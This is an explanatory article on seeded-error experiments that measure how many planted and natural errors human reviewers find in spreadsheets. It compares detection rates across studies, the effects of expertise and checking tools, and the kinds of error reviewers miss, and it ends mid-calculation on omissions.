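# How well human reviewers find seeded errors in spreadsheets and documents

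## How a seeded-error experiment works

A seeded-error experiment measures how well people check work. A researcher plants a known number of errors, called *seeded errors*, in a correct spreadsheet or document, gives it to reviewers and counts how many of the errors they report. *Natural errors* are those that people make unintentionally while building a spreadsheet or writing a document. Researchers have run these experiments on spreadsheets since the early 1990s, often with business students and sometimes with accountants and other professionals. The results are relevant to the *sign-off*, a named person's approval of a piece of work before anyone uses it, and to the output of AI *agents*, systems that carry out a multi-step task, such as building a workbook, with little supervision.

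### Cells, formulas and silent errors

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, and C15 is the cell in column C and row 15. A cell holds a label, a typed number or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, used a workbook that projects a construction company's expenses over five years. One of its formulas, `=C15*(1+$B$6)`, raises the previous year's payroll in C15 by the growth rate in B6. When someone copies this formula one column to the right, the program changes it to `=D15*(1+$B$6)`. C15 becomes D15, but the dollar signs keep the reference to B6 fixed. A whole row of projections can therefore be copied from one formula, and any mistake in the original appears in every copy. A *distinct formula* is a formula written once, not counting its copies in other cells.

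A mistake in one cell also carries into the cells calculated from it. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to build a small spreadsheet for two bids on a wall, one in brick and one in lava rock. A crew of two works three eight-hour days, or 48 hours in total. At $10 an hour plus 20% for fringe benefits, labour costs $576. Brick adds $480, and a 30% margin brings the brick bid to $1,373. The most common mistake, 11 of the students' 30, was to forget that the crew had two members. This lowers the hours to 24, labour to $288 and the brick bid to $998, and makes ten cells wrong in all, from the hours down to the two bids.

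A programming error often makes a program crash, but a spreadsheet error usually produces only a wrong number, which users may not recognise as wrong (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010, *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*).

### How many errors authors leave behind

The *cell error rate* is the share of cells that contain an error, excluding cells that are wrong only because they depend on another cell. The forgotten crew member counts as one error, no matter how many other cells it makes wrong. Panko's model solution had 25 cells, so 72 students had 1,800 cells to get right. They made 30 errors, a rate of 1.7%, on a task he had designed to be easy. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Panko gives 1% to 5% as the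 usual range for mental work of this difficulty, including writing program code.

Spreadsheets in real use seem to lie towards the lower end. In *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009), trained auditors examined 50 of them, containing 270,722 formula cells. The auditors found errors in 1.79% of those cells counting poor practices, such as typing a number into a formula where a reference belongs, and in 0.87% counting only wrong results. Both figures are probably too low, because the auditors could not question the people who built the files and did not count a suspicious formula as an error unless they were sure it was wrong.

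An older field average of 5.2% has weaker support because it rested mainly on 30 financial models in which auditors had raised "issues" about early drafts. Without those models, Powell and colleagues get 1.3%, from only 13 spreadsheets. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, also question laboratory rates, because one person builds a laboratory spreadsheet in a short sitting, whereas a team may work on an operational one for months and use it repeatedly.

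These percentages depend on whether copies of a mistake are counted separately. The 50 working spreadsheets contained 483 separate mistakes, which covered 4,855 cells, or about ten cells each. Aurigemma and Panko counted a mistake that recurred in both years of a forecast as a single error. A reader comparing two studies has to check whether each reports a rate per formula cell or per distinct formula.

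Even a rate of 1% matters, because a total depends on many cells. Suppose that every cell has the same chance *e* of containing an error, and that errors occur independently of one another. One cell is then correct with probability 1 − *e*, and all *n* cells behind a total are correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

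| Cell error rate | Chance of at least one error in 25 cells | Chance of at least one error in 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% | over 99% |

The wall task allows a check. At 1.7% over 25 cells the formula gives 35%, and 27 of the 72 students, or 38%, handed in a wrong model. (The same paper claims that a 1% rate over ten or twenty cells makes an error nearly certain. That is a slip: the formula gives 10% and 18%.)

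The formula's assumptions are rough. Copies of one formula are right or wrong together, so *n* should count distinct formulas. Errors also cluster, which leaves more files without errors than the formula predicts. In the sample of 50 files, one had errors in 28% of its formula cells, while nearly half had errors in less than 2%. Not every error affects a figure that people care about, either. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, examined 25 working spreadsheets and found that many errors had no effect on the numbers. Still, the auditors of the 50 files found at least one error in 47 of them and at least one wrong result in 43, so it is sensible to assume that a large workbook contains errors until somebody has looked for them.

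### Inspection, testing, auditing and glancing

People look for errors in several ways, and researchers use the names for these loosely. *Inspection* means reading every formula in a spreadsheet, or every statement in a document, to find all the errors. Most of the experiments measure inspection, even when researchers call it "auditing" or "debugging".

An auditor in the accountant's sense samples cases to form an opinion of how well an organisation controls a process, and does not try to find every error. Some reviewers sample only the parts that look risky, such as long formulas and links between worksheets. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, doubts that this works well, because there are probably tens of ordinary formulas for every obviously risky one, so the ordinary ones are likely to contain more errors in total.

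Glancing over the results to see whether they look reasonable is quick and common in offices. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, compares it to treating a cold with whiskey, which is popular but does little good. People who spot a few errors this way feel they are good at finding errors, and people who spot none assume the spreadsheet has none. For the wall, a bid of $998 looks about as reasonable as one of $1,373 to anyone who has not done the sum.

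Programmers rely heavily on input-output testing. The tester enters chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer, which must come from a source outside the program, called an *oracle*. For a program that opens customer accounts, the tester can simply enter a new customer and check whether the account exists. A five-year forecast has no such obvious oracle. In most cases nobody did the calculation before the spreadsheet existed, and the only practical way to get a second answer may be to build a second spreadsheet, whose author will make errors too.

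Choosing the inputs is also hard. The number of possible combinations grows very fast, and people tend to pick values that will confirm their work. Testing still has one good use, which is to check a workbook after a change. The tester can enter the old inputs again and see whether any result changed that should have stayed the same. The old version serves as the oracle, though its own results may be wrong.

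Reviewers don't need separately calculated totals to inspect a spreadsheet, because they compare each formula with what it should do. Whether they find the errors depends on their attention and understanding, and the experiments measure how often they succeed.

### Planting the errors and instructing the reviewers

An experimenter gets round the oracle problem by starting from a version known to be correct. Bishop and McDaid adapted a workbook from an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin, so that they could compare results. It had three worksheets, for payroll, office expenses and the five-year projection. Into these they put 42 errors:

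- 26 formula errors, such as a sum over the wrong range
- 8 data entry errors, such as a negative value or a number entered as text
- 4 violations of company rules, such as overtime pay for an employee who is not eligible
- 4 clerical errors, such as misspellings.

Some of the errors are obvious once pointed out. One formula tests whether expenses have grown by a factor of more than 104, while the neighbouring formulas in its row use 1.04. Elsewhere, the last cell in a row of growth formulas contains a typed number, 235600.

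Researchers also sort errors by how they arise. A *planning error* is a mistake in what the author intended to enter, such as the wrong calculation. An *execution error* is a slip in entering something correctly planned, such as a reference to the wrong cell. An *omission error* leaves out something the model or document needs, such as the second member of the wall crew. One cell can contain more than one type. In Bishop and McDaid's projection, the formula for fixed office expenses was `'Office Expenses'!F10*4` when it should have been `'Office Expenses'!F18`. The reference to F10 was an execution error, and multiplying by four was a planning error because F18 already held a yearly amount.

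Thirteen professionals, most of them accountants, received the workbook by email and had no time limit. Thirty-four accounting and finance students worked on it in a 60-minute class. A page of instructions explained the purpose and the task, which was to correct errors directly in the spreadsheet, and listed the company's rules, including one that only employees with code B or C may receive overtime. Without that rule, nobody could have recognised an improper overtime payment, so the instructions partly determine which errors a reviewer can find. They also affect what reviewers look for. Howe and Simkin had told their students that there might be spelling errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants corrected fewer than one in five clerical errors, and most of the professionals considered such errors irrelevant.

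Other experimenters tell reviewers as little as possible. Aurigemma and Panko said only that the spreadsheet might have one or more errors. A reviewer who knows that there are eight errors can keep searching until they find all eight, but someone checking a real workbook doesn't know how many it has.

With the errors in place, the researcher can change one condition and measure how many errors reviewers find. *An Evaluation of a Structured Spreadsheet Development Methodology* (2008) describes an experiment in which 64 students in four groups had the same amount of time to find 10 seeded errors. The model had a different layout in each of the two stages. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues had 113 MBA students search for eight errors to learn whether the presentation of the spreadsheet and its formulas affects how many errors people find.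 In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had 60 students search for eight errors alone and then again in groups of three, which let him separate the individual's contribution from the group's.

### Scoring the reports

The *detection rate* is the share of existing errors that a reviewer or team reports. A *false alarm* is a correct item that a reviewer reports as an error. An *escaped error* is one that remains after the review.

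In a spreadsheet with 8 seeded errors, a reviewer might report 7 cells, 5 with seeded errors and 2 that are correct. The detection rate is then 5/8, or 62.5%, and there are two false alarms. If the author repairs the five errors found, three remain. Careful experimenters record false alarms separately because the detection rate ignores them, so a reviewer who marked every cell would score 100%. In practice, somebody must also check each false alarm, and an author who "corrects" a correct cell adds a new error. Panko (2007) cites an experiment in which students with a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions.

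A score can count the errors reviewers find or the errors they correct. For the fixed office expenses, 38% of Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected the formula and another 46% noticed that something was wrong but amended it incorrectly, so the group scored 84% for detection and 38% for correction. Aurigemma and Panko recorded detection and correction separately by having reviewers write down the cell, the error and the proposed repair, without changing anything.

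Researchers who plant errors know how many they planted, so they can calculate the share that reviewers detect. They can't do this by searching working spreadsheets, because an error that every inspector misses is never counted. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones, since people who invent errors tend to choose simple ones. For this reason, Aurigemma and Panko gave their reviewers spreadsheets with natural errors instead.

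## How many errors one reviewer finds

A reviewer working alone on a small spreadsheet usually finds between half and two thirds of the seeded errors. Most groups of students and accountants have scored in or near this range, whether they checked a single page with eight errors or three worksheets with more than 40.

### The main experiments

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues had 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students check six small spreadsheets with up to two errors in each. The volunteers found about 55% of the errors, which the researchers describe as simple and conspicuous. In 1996, Galletta and colleagues tested 113 MBA students, who each checked one page in one of five formats and found about half of its eight errors.

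Panko got a somewhat higher result in 1999. Sixty undergraduates in management information systems searched a spreadsheet for eight errors, and he took steps to keep them from rushing. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% after pooling their findings in groups of three. The spreadsheet was small. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper about spreadsheets in financial reporting, puts it at about 20 distinct formulas, which took the students roughly 45 minutes, or a little over two minutes per formula.

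Howe and Simkin's 2006 experiment was the largest, with 228 students. Bishop and McDaid, who later adapted the workbook, give the experiment's overall detection rate as 67%. The rates were 72% for data entry errors, 66% for clerical errors, 60% for violations of company rules and 54% for formula errors. The overall rate may be a few points too high, because about half of all the errors would have to be data entry errors for it to reach 67%. Howe and Simkin's version had ten clerical errors and 33 others. If the 33 had roughly the same mix as in Bishop and McDaid's version, where formula errors are by far the largest group, the overall rate would be about 60%.

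Bishop and McDaid's 13 professionals corrected 72% of the 42 errors in the test workbook, and their 34 students corrected 58%. These are correction rates rather than detection rates, and they rise to 77% and 63% without the four clerical errors, which few participants corrected.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Material | Seeded errors | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 CPAs and 30 MBA students | Six small spreadsheets | Up to 12 | About 55% found |
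| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | One page, in five formats | 8 | About 50% found |
| Panko, 1999, working alone | 60 undergraduates | One spreadsheet, about 20 distinct formulas | 8 | 63% found |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | Company workbook | 43 | 67% found, as reported |
| Bishop and McDaid, students | 34 accounting and finance students | Three worksheets adapted from Howe and Simkin | 42 | 58% corrected |
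| Bishop and McDaid, professionals | 13, mostly accountants | The same three worksheets | 42 | 72% corrected |

Reviewers also miss many of the errors that people make naturally when building spreadsheets. Aurigemma and Panko had students inspect 44 spreadsheets, each a two-year income forecast that another student had built from a written description. The inspectors checked one spreadsheet each and found 54 of the 97 natural errors, or 56%.

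### Two pooled averages

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) gives an overall average of 63%, from eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants. Panko (2016) gives 60%, from nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Neither paper lists the experiments it averaged. The five in the table had 508 participants in total, so even if both averages include all five, about half of the participants in each came from other experiments.

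The difference probably comes from one added experiment with a low result. If each experiment counts equally, a ninth result of 36% pulls an average of 63% down to 60%:

(8 × 63% + 36%) / 9 = 60%

Adding Anderson's 2004 experiment, in which 65 experienced spreadsheet users found 37% of the errors, would fit the change in the average. It would also raise the total number of people from 982 to just over 1,000. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and Panko may have changed the list in other ways. It also assumes that the average gives every experiment equal weight. If larger experiments count for more, the average would have moved this far only if those 65 people had found about 15% of the errors.

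The three points make little practical difference, because the groups in the table range from 50% to 72%. The result depends on the reviewer, the material and the errors in it, and an average mixes these together.

### Accounting knowledge and spreadsheet experience

In 1993, Galletta and colleagues studied whether accounting knowledge and spreadsheet skill help reviewers find errors. They distinguished two corresponding kinds of error, which Powell and colleagues illustrate with depreciation, the yearly loss in value of something a company owns. Someone who misunderstands depreciation makes a *domain error*, while someone who understands it but gives Excel's depreciation function, SLN, the wrong cell reference makes a *device error*.

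The accountants found more of the accounting errors than the students did, but were no faster. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the shortest time.

The researchers credit both kinds of expertise with a better "error-finding rate" in this experiment, while Panko reports that experienced spreadsheet users did not find more errors than inexperienced ones. Both can be true if "rate" means errors found per minute.

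It makes sense that knowledge of the subject helps, because a formula can work perfectly and still calculate the wrong thing, and a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant accounting rule can't check it against that rule. Even a novice can notice that a sum stops one row short, since that mainly requires looking.

Bishop and McDaid say that their results contradict the finding about formula errors. Their professionals corrected 79% of the 26 formula errors and their students 63%. In a second paper on the experiment, *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), they tested whether such gaps could be due to chance. If the two groups were equally good, a gap this large in the professionals' favour would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments by one test, and about nine times in 1,000 by another that makes fewer assumptions about the scores. The professionals were also clearly better at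 correcting violations of company rules, at 85% against 65%. The gaps for data entry and clerical errors were small enough to be due to chance. The professionals were also faster, averaging 28 minutes against the students' 36.

Bishop and McDaid suspect that the 1993 experiment missed the effect because its participants rated their own spreadsheet expertise. The results also differ because Galletta and colleagues counted errors found, whereas Bishop and McDaid counted errors repaired, and repairing a formula takes more skill with the program than noticing that it is wrong. Only 12% of the students correctly repaired the formula for fixed office expenses, compared with 38% of the professionals.

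Bishop and McDaid also didn't isolate the effect of spreadsheet experience. Their professionals were mostly accountants and analysts, who differ from second-year students in age, working habits and knowledge of business, and they had no time limit. The 1993 experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, because each person had at most 12 errors to find and only some of them were in formulas.

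Professionals therefore probably do check better than students, but it is unclear how much of this comes from experience with spreadsheets. They don't do better on every error. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook should have given a warning when expenses passed 70,000, but its limit was set to 7,000. A note on the spreadsheet gave the right number. Only 38% of the professionals (five people) corrected the formula, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell exactly twice, and none of them corrected it on the second visit. Those who corrected it had spent 14 seconds there the first time, and the others slightly less. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the logic so easily that they didn't look closely at the number. With so few people, the difference could also be chance.

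Practice in looking for errors may help in a way that building spreadsheets does not. In *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection*, Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001) found that success seemed to depend on earlier practice at detecting errors, the type of error and how prominent it was.

### Where reviewers looked

Bishop and McDaid built a recorder into the workbook to log every cell a participant selected or changed, and the time. Participants knew about the recorder, but it ran in their own copies of Excel and needed no observer. Bishop and McDaid counted a cell as inspected if a participant edited it or selected it for more than 0.3 seconds.

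The students and the professionals both gave more attention to formulas than to typed data, and most of all to totals. In a row of copied formulas, they tended to check the first and skip many of the others, the students more so than the professionals. This saves time if the formulas are true copies, but it can miss an error further along, like the typed number at the end of a row of growth formulas.

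People who inspected more cells corrected more errors. The share of cells inspected accounts for about 62% of the variation in the share of errors corrected, and the line that best fits the results is roughly

errors corrected (%) = 8 + 0.77 × cells inspected (%)

Someone who inspects 64% of the cells should thus correct about 57% of the errors, and someone who inspects 90% should correct about 77%.

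In an experiment by Bishop and McDaid with 16 software development students, getting reviewers to inspect more cells barely raised the share of errors they corrected. Eight students had a button that highlighted every cell they had not yet inspected. They inspected 90% of the cells on average and corrected 62% of the errors. The eight without the button inspected 64% and corrected 59%. The gain was three points, while the line relating cells inspected to errors corrected predicts 20. Both groups corrected 63% of the formula errors.

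Groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, the likely explanation is that careful reviewers both visit more cells and check each one better. Getting a less careful reviewer to visit more cells would then do little good, because someone can select a cell for a third of a second without checking its formula.

### Paper, screen and formulas

In the 1996 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, two groups of students worked from a printout and two on screen. In each pair, one group could see the formulas and the other saw only the resulting numbers. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its value.

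Students with a conventional printout found more errors than students at a screen, but they took longer, and the extra time may explain part of the gain. Being able to see the formulas made no discernible difference, which is surprising because inspection consists of reading formulas. Perhaps the students who had the formulas hardly read them, or the eight errors were just as easy to spot in the numbers. The special printout didn't raise detection either. Students who described different ways of searching for errors seemed to perform differently.

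The special printout did appear to reduce false alarms, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a further experiment to confirm it. If the result holds, the format could still save the work of following them up. Bishop and McDaid's results cover only the seeded errors, so they don't show whether professionals raise fewer false alarms than students or introduce fewer errors into correct cells.

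Many guides recommend naming cells to make formulas easier to read. For example, `=C15*(1+$B$6)` might become `=C15*(1+PayrollGrowth)`. In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges*, McKeever, McDaid and Bishop (2009) added names to Bishop and McDaid's workbook and gave it to 21 students. These students corrected significantly fewer errors than the earlier students, whose workbook had no names.

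That comparison is weak, because the 21 were computing students and the earlier 34 studied accounting and finance, as *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Spreadsheet Debugging Performance?* (2010) explains. But *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (2011) reports lower performance with names in a second trial. One possible reason is that a name hides the cell's address, so a reviewer has to look it up to check that the name refers to the right place. That can't be the whole reason, because performance fell across the workbook, apparently not only in formulas that used names.

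### A tool that lists what to check

Grigoreanu, Burnett and Robertson, in *A Strategy-Centric Approach to the Design of End-User Debugging Tools*, report a much larger gain from StratCel, an Excel add-in they built. StratCel turns a workbook into a to-do list, with one item for each group of matching formulas. The user marks each item as checked or for another look. Each item has a description of what the cells should do, and formulas that don't match their neighbours start out marked for attention.

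The researchers tested StratCel on a college gradebook with 1,718 cells, 288 of which held formulas. It contained 12 known errors, most of them natural ones that the professor and later users had made. Five people from a knitting circle and an archery club had 45 minutes to find and fix the errors with StratCel. They found 9.0 on average and fixed 8.0, compared with 4.5 and 2.0 for eight people in an earlier study who had only standard Excel. Even the two beginners in the StratCel group found at least nine errors. The group also found two errors that the researchers had overlooked.

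However, StratCel had already flagged six of the 12 errors, all formulas that didn't match their neighbours, and all five users found those six. They found an average of only three of the other six. Most people in the earlier study had trouble with the inconsistent formulas, so the flags may account for most or all of the gain.

Standard Excel also marks suspicious cells with a small green triangle, but its many false alarms overwhelmed most of the earlier group. StratCel highlights only inconsistent formulas. Grigoreanu and colleagues conclude that a tool should give only a few warnings, most of them correct, even if it misses some kinds of error.

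Five and eight people are very few, and the researchers took their comparison group from another study instead of assigning people to groups at random. Panko's *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* asks for random assignment and at least 30 to 50 participants per condition. StratCel is promising but needs a trial that meets this standard. The same reservation applies to the experiments with the highlighting button and with named cells.

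### Professionals and real workbooks

Most of the reviewers in these experiments were students with no stake in the result. A company could reasonably object that its own staff are more experienced, know the business and have to answer for mistakes. Some evidence supports this objection. Bishop and McDaid's professionals did 14 points better than their students, and the CPAs in the 1993 study were better at finding accounting errors. An experienced reviewer with a small, tidy workbook may well find three quarters of the errors that matter.

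Experienced reviewers still miss many errors. Half the participants in the 1993 study were CPAs, yet participants overall missed 45% of the errors that the researchers considered simple. Panko notes that studies using the same detection task have often produced similar results regardless of who did the checking.

The experiments are also easier than real work because their spreadsheets contain fewer formulas. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on department servers in two organisations, which averaged more than 4,000 formulas each. Another collection, from the energy company Enron, has 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, with about 2,200 formula cells in each. Panko's students had about 20 distinct formulas to inspect. If each distinct formula in a workbook of 4,000 fills ten cells, a reviewer has 400 distinct formulas to inspect, which would take 15 hours at the students' pace.

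Real workbooks are also often less orderly. Bishop and McDaid describe theirs as small, well structured and requiring little specialist knowledge. They leave open whether their findings apply to larger, poorly structured files, though they expect experts to outperform novices on those too.

One person inspecting program code, which is more complex material, finds 20% to 40% of the errors, according to Panko. Aurigemma and Panko had earlier given a range of 40% to 60% for software engineers. Even the higher range is no better than the students' rate on a one-page spreadsheet.

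The eight people who checked the gradebook without StratCel come closest to a test of experienced users on a real file. Six called themselves spreadsheet experts and two called themselves intermediate. In 45 minutes they found an average of 38% of the 12 known errors, with individual scores ranging from one error to nine. Eight people are too few for a firm estimate. They might have found more with more time, but 38% could also be too high, because the gradebook may contain errors that nobody has noticed. When one experienced reviewer checks a large workbook, it is safer to expect them to find at most half the errors than to expect the 72% that professionals found in a small one.

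## Which errors reviewers miss

Some errors get past almost every reviewer, while more than half of reviewers notice others. The clearest evidence comes from Anderson's 2004 experiment, in which 65 people found 37% of the errors on average. They had used spreadsheets for 6.8 years on average and spent about five hours a week on them. Anderson enlarged the one-page spreadsheet from Galletta and colleagues' 1996 experiment, planted 15 errors in it and recorded what people did in a simulation of Excel. Aurigemma and Panko reprint the result for each error:

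| Seeded error | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|
| Omits a variable | 58% |
| Incorrect range | 57% |
| Sum counts additional cells | 57% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% |
| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% |
| Incomplete range | 52% |
| COUNTIF, first error | 51% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Sums values when it should not | 17% |
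| Number stored as text | 15% |
| COUNTIF, second error | 8% |
| VLOOKUP | 6% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% |

One reviewer out of 65 (2%) found the date problem. Fewer than one in five reviewers found each of the last five errors, and without those five the average would have been 50%, similar to the results of other experiments. The choice of errors can therefore change the average considerably. It is also hard to predict from a short description which errors will be difficult to find. Two of the errors involved COUNTIF, a function that counts the cells that meet a condition, but 51% of reviewers found one and 8% found the other.

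The reprinted table may contain a mistake. Three errors have identical rates, 57% for people and 9% for the automatic checking tools that Anderson also tried, yet the difference between people and tools is "significant" for one of them and "highly significant" for the other two. Panko (2016) counts 14 errors in this experiment, possibly because he took one of the three rows for a duplicate. However, the 15 rows average 36.5%, close to the stated 37%, and dropping one of the three would lower the average to 35%, so all 15 rows probably belong in the table. One of the three rates could still be wrong, because an error of 20 points in one row would change the average by little more than one point. The range from 2% to 58% doesn't depend on these rows.

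### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer can compare a formula with its label, with the formulas around it and with what they know about the business. Execution errors often show up in the first two comparisons, because the rest of the spreadsheet indicates what the author meant to enter. A planning error can pass both because the author entered what they intended, and an omission may leave no cell to compare.

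Take a shop that sells its goods for 25% more than it paid for them. Its income statement has five lines, with the first year in column B and the second in column C. This is the second year, without errors:

| Row | Line | Entry in column C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue | `600000` | $600,000 |
| 2 | Cost of goods sold | `=C1/1.25` | $480,000 |
| 3 | Operating expenses | `65000` | $65,000 |
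| 4 | Tax at 20% | `=(C1-C2-C3)*20%` | $11,000 |
| 5 | Net income | `=C1-C2-C3-C4` | $44,000 |

Suppose the author makes an execution error by clicking on the wrong tax figure and entering `=C1-C2-C3-B4` in the last row. The formula subtracts the first year's tax of $8,000, and net income comes to $47,000. One of the four references is to column B instead of column C, while the matching formula for the first year refers only to its own column. A reviewer can notice this without knowing anything about shops or tax.

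A planning error would be to mistake the 25% for a share of the selling price and calculate the cost of goods as `=C1*75%`. The cost then falls to $450,000 and net income rises to $68,000. The formula is tidy, fits its label and is the same in both years, so only someone who knows how the shop sets its prices can tell that it is wrong.

As an example of an omission, suppose the author forgot to include the $15,000 a year in interest that the shop pays on a loan. Including it would reduce tax to $8,000 and net income from $44,000 to $32,000. Every formula in the statement correctly calculates what its label describes, so a reviewer could read all of them carefully and find nothing to report. To notice the missing line, the reviewer would have to know about the loan or compare the statement with a list of the shop's costs.

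Anderson's results fit this account only in part. Between 42% and 57% of reviewers found the errors involving a wrong cell or range, which they could see by checking what the formula referred to. Fewer found the formula that added instead of multiplying, or the sum that should not have been a sum. Only 15% noticed the number stored as text, although that is a simple slip. The error leaves a trace, but people can easily overlook it because the cell looks much like any other number, even though Excel's SUM function leaves it out of the total. Of the checking tools, 82% caught it.

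### Planning and execution errors in students' forecasts

Aurigemma and Panko tested the distinction on the 97 natural errors in their students' income forecasts. The inspectors found 56% of these errors. The students had taken two semesters of accounting and learned Excel. The researchers knew the correct solution, so they could identify the errors without relying on the inspectors.

Most of the errors were planning errors:

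| Kind of error | Number | Found by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | 81 | 39 (48%) |
| Execution errors | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| All errors, as reported | 97 | 54 (56%) |

The inspectors missed just over half of the planning errors and just under a third of the execution errors. The difference is in the expected direction, but 16 execution errors are too few to show how large it is. If the two kinds were equally easy to find, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten.

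The counts also don't add up. The inspectors found 39 planning errors and 11 execution errors, which makes 50 rather than 54. Aurigemma and Panko explain in a note that they could not classify four errors, and the inspectors may have found all four. But the 81 planning errors and 16 execution errors already account for all 97 errors, leaving no room for another four. If the four unclassified errors were counted among the 81, the inspectors found 51% of the planning errors. If they were counted among the 16, the inspectors found 92% of the execution errors. Planning errors remain harder to find in both cases.

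The reported number of inspectors is also inconsistent, with 44 in one passage and 33 in another. 44 is more likely, since each inspector checked one forecast and there were 44 forecasts.

The inspectors were students, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to inspect by hand or use checking tools. This weakens the comparison of people with tools more than the comparison of planning errors with execution errors, because the same inspectors looked for both types of error. The larger uncertainty is whether experienced staff, who know the business, would show the same gap.

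### Are planted errors too easy?

An obvious objection to seeded-error experiments is that reviewers may find planted errors more easily than natural ones. Software engineers know this problem from a method that Mills developed in 1972 to estimate how many errors remain in a program. One member of a team plants errors, and another looks for errors without knowing which ones are planted. If the tester finds the same share of both kinds, then

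natural errors in total ≈ natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

If someone plants 10 errors and a tester finds 6 of them along with 12 natural errors, the estimate is 12 × 10/6 = 20 natural errors, so 8 remain. But if the natural errors were harder to find and the tester found only 40% of them, there were 30 in total and 18 remain. According to the software research that Aurigemma and Panko review, people who plant errors may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. Planting errors has given good estimates of the easy errors left in a program and poor estimates of the difficult ones.

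For spreadsheets, the inspectors' 56% detection rate is the best available answer to the objection. It is not far below the 63% average for seeded errors in Aurigemma and Panko's 2014 paper. If natural errors in small spreadsheets were much harder to find, the inspectors should have done much worse. The result therefore supports using the seeded-error experiments as a rough guide to what share of the errors one person finds in someone else's small spreadsheet.

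A different mix of errors could account for a gap of this size. At their rates of 48% and 69%, the inspectors would find 58% of the errors in a spreadsheet with equal numbers of planning and execution errors. With the mix in the students' forecasts, the figure is 52%, excluding the four finds that the researchers did not classify.

Despite the similar averages, the results for checking tools suggest that Anderson's planted errors differed from the errors in the student forecasts. The 11 tools in Anderson's experiment caught an average of 27% of the planted errors. In the student forecasts, two tools usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 attempts, or about 0.5%. The tests differed, and Aurigemma and Panko used only the functions that flag suspicious cells, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the planted errors left many more signs that a program can detect.

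The forecasts also came from one short task and from students with the same training, so they are weak evidence about the natural errors in a workbook that several people have changed over the years. Panko advises researchers to avoid seeded errors where they can and to use errors that people made while building spreadsheets in experiments. These errors are more realistic, and the researcher still knows the right answer, which is the main advantage of seeding.

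### Omissions

Sets of planted errors are probably least realistic in having so few omissions. Aurigemma and Panko point out that neither Anderson's spreadsheet nor the one in an earlier test of checking tools had many omissions, or many errors that required knowledge of the subject. Yet omissions are common in spreadsheets that people build from a written description. Panko reports that they made up 31% of the errors in one experiment. In another, by Brown and Gould, counting omissions raised the share of spreadsheets with an error from 44% to 63%.

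The share was higher still in the wall task, where 17 of the 30 errors were omissions. Panko later attributed this to the task's wording, which gave the crew size, number of days and hours per day in two short sentences, more than many students could keep in mind at once. The wall task is therefore a poor guide to how common omissions are in general, although real instructions can be just as crowded.

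Panko's *Hitting the Wall* cites a study by Allwood of people solving statistics problems. The participants didn't often leave things out, but when they did, they rarely noticed, so omissions made up a disproportionate share of the errors left at the end.

Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives rough detection rates for three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
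| Slip or lapse | Typing a wrong number, pointing to the wrong cell | 85% to 99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong calculation | 40% to 60% |
| Modelling error | Leaving out something the model needs | About 0% |

The middle range agrees well with the 48% for natural planning errors. The other two look too extreme for a reviewer checking someone else's work. Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors found 69% of the execution errors, and only 55% of Anderson's reviewers noticed the 25 that should have been C25. Panko drew on studies of people building spreadsheets as well as people checking them. Builders correct many slips as they type, which could explain why his rate for slips is so high.

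The figure of about zero for omissions also seems to conflict with Anderson's experiment, in which the omitted variable was the error that most people found, but the two may describe different situations. If a formula leaves out a quantity that appears elsewhere on the sheet, a reviewer who reads the formula can notice that the quantity is missing. The reviewer has no such clue when the author has forgotten a whole line, such as the interest on the shop's loan, because the sheet contains no formula to question and no unused number. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko rejects the suggestion that a forgotten cost item would leave a blank row, since an author who forgets one of ten costs will build a table of nine.

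Omissions can lower the overall detection rate a good deal. Suppose that 31% of the errors in a workbook are omissions, and that a reviewer finds 60% of the other errors but none of the omissions. The reviewer then finds

0.69 × 60% = 41%

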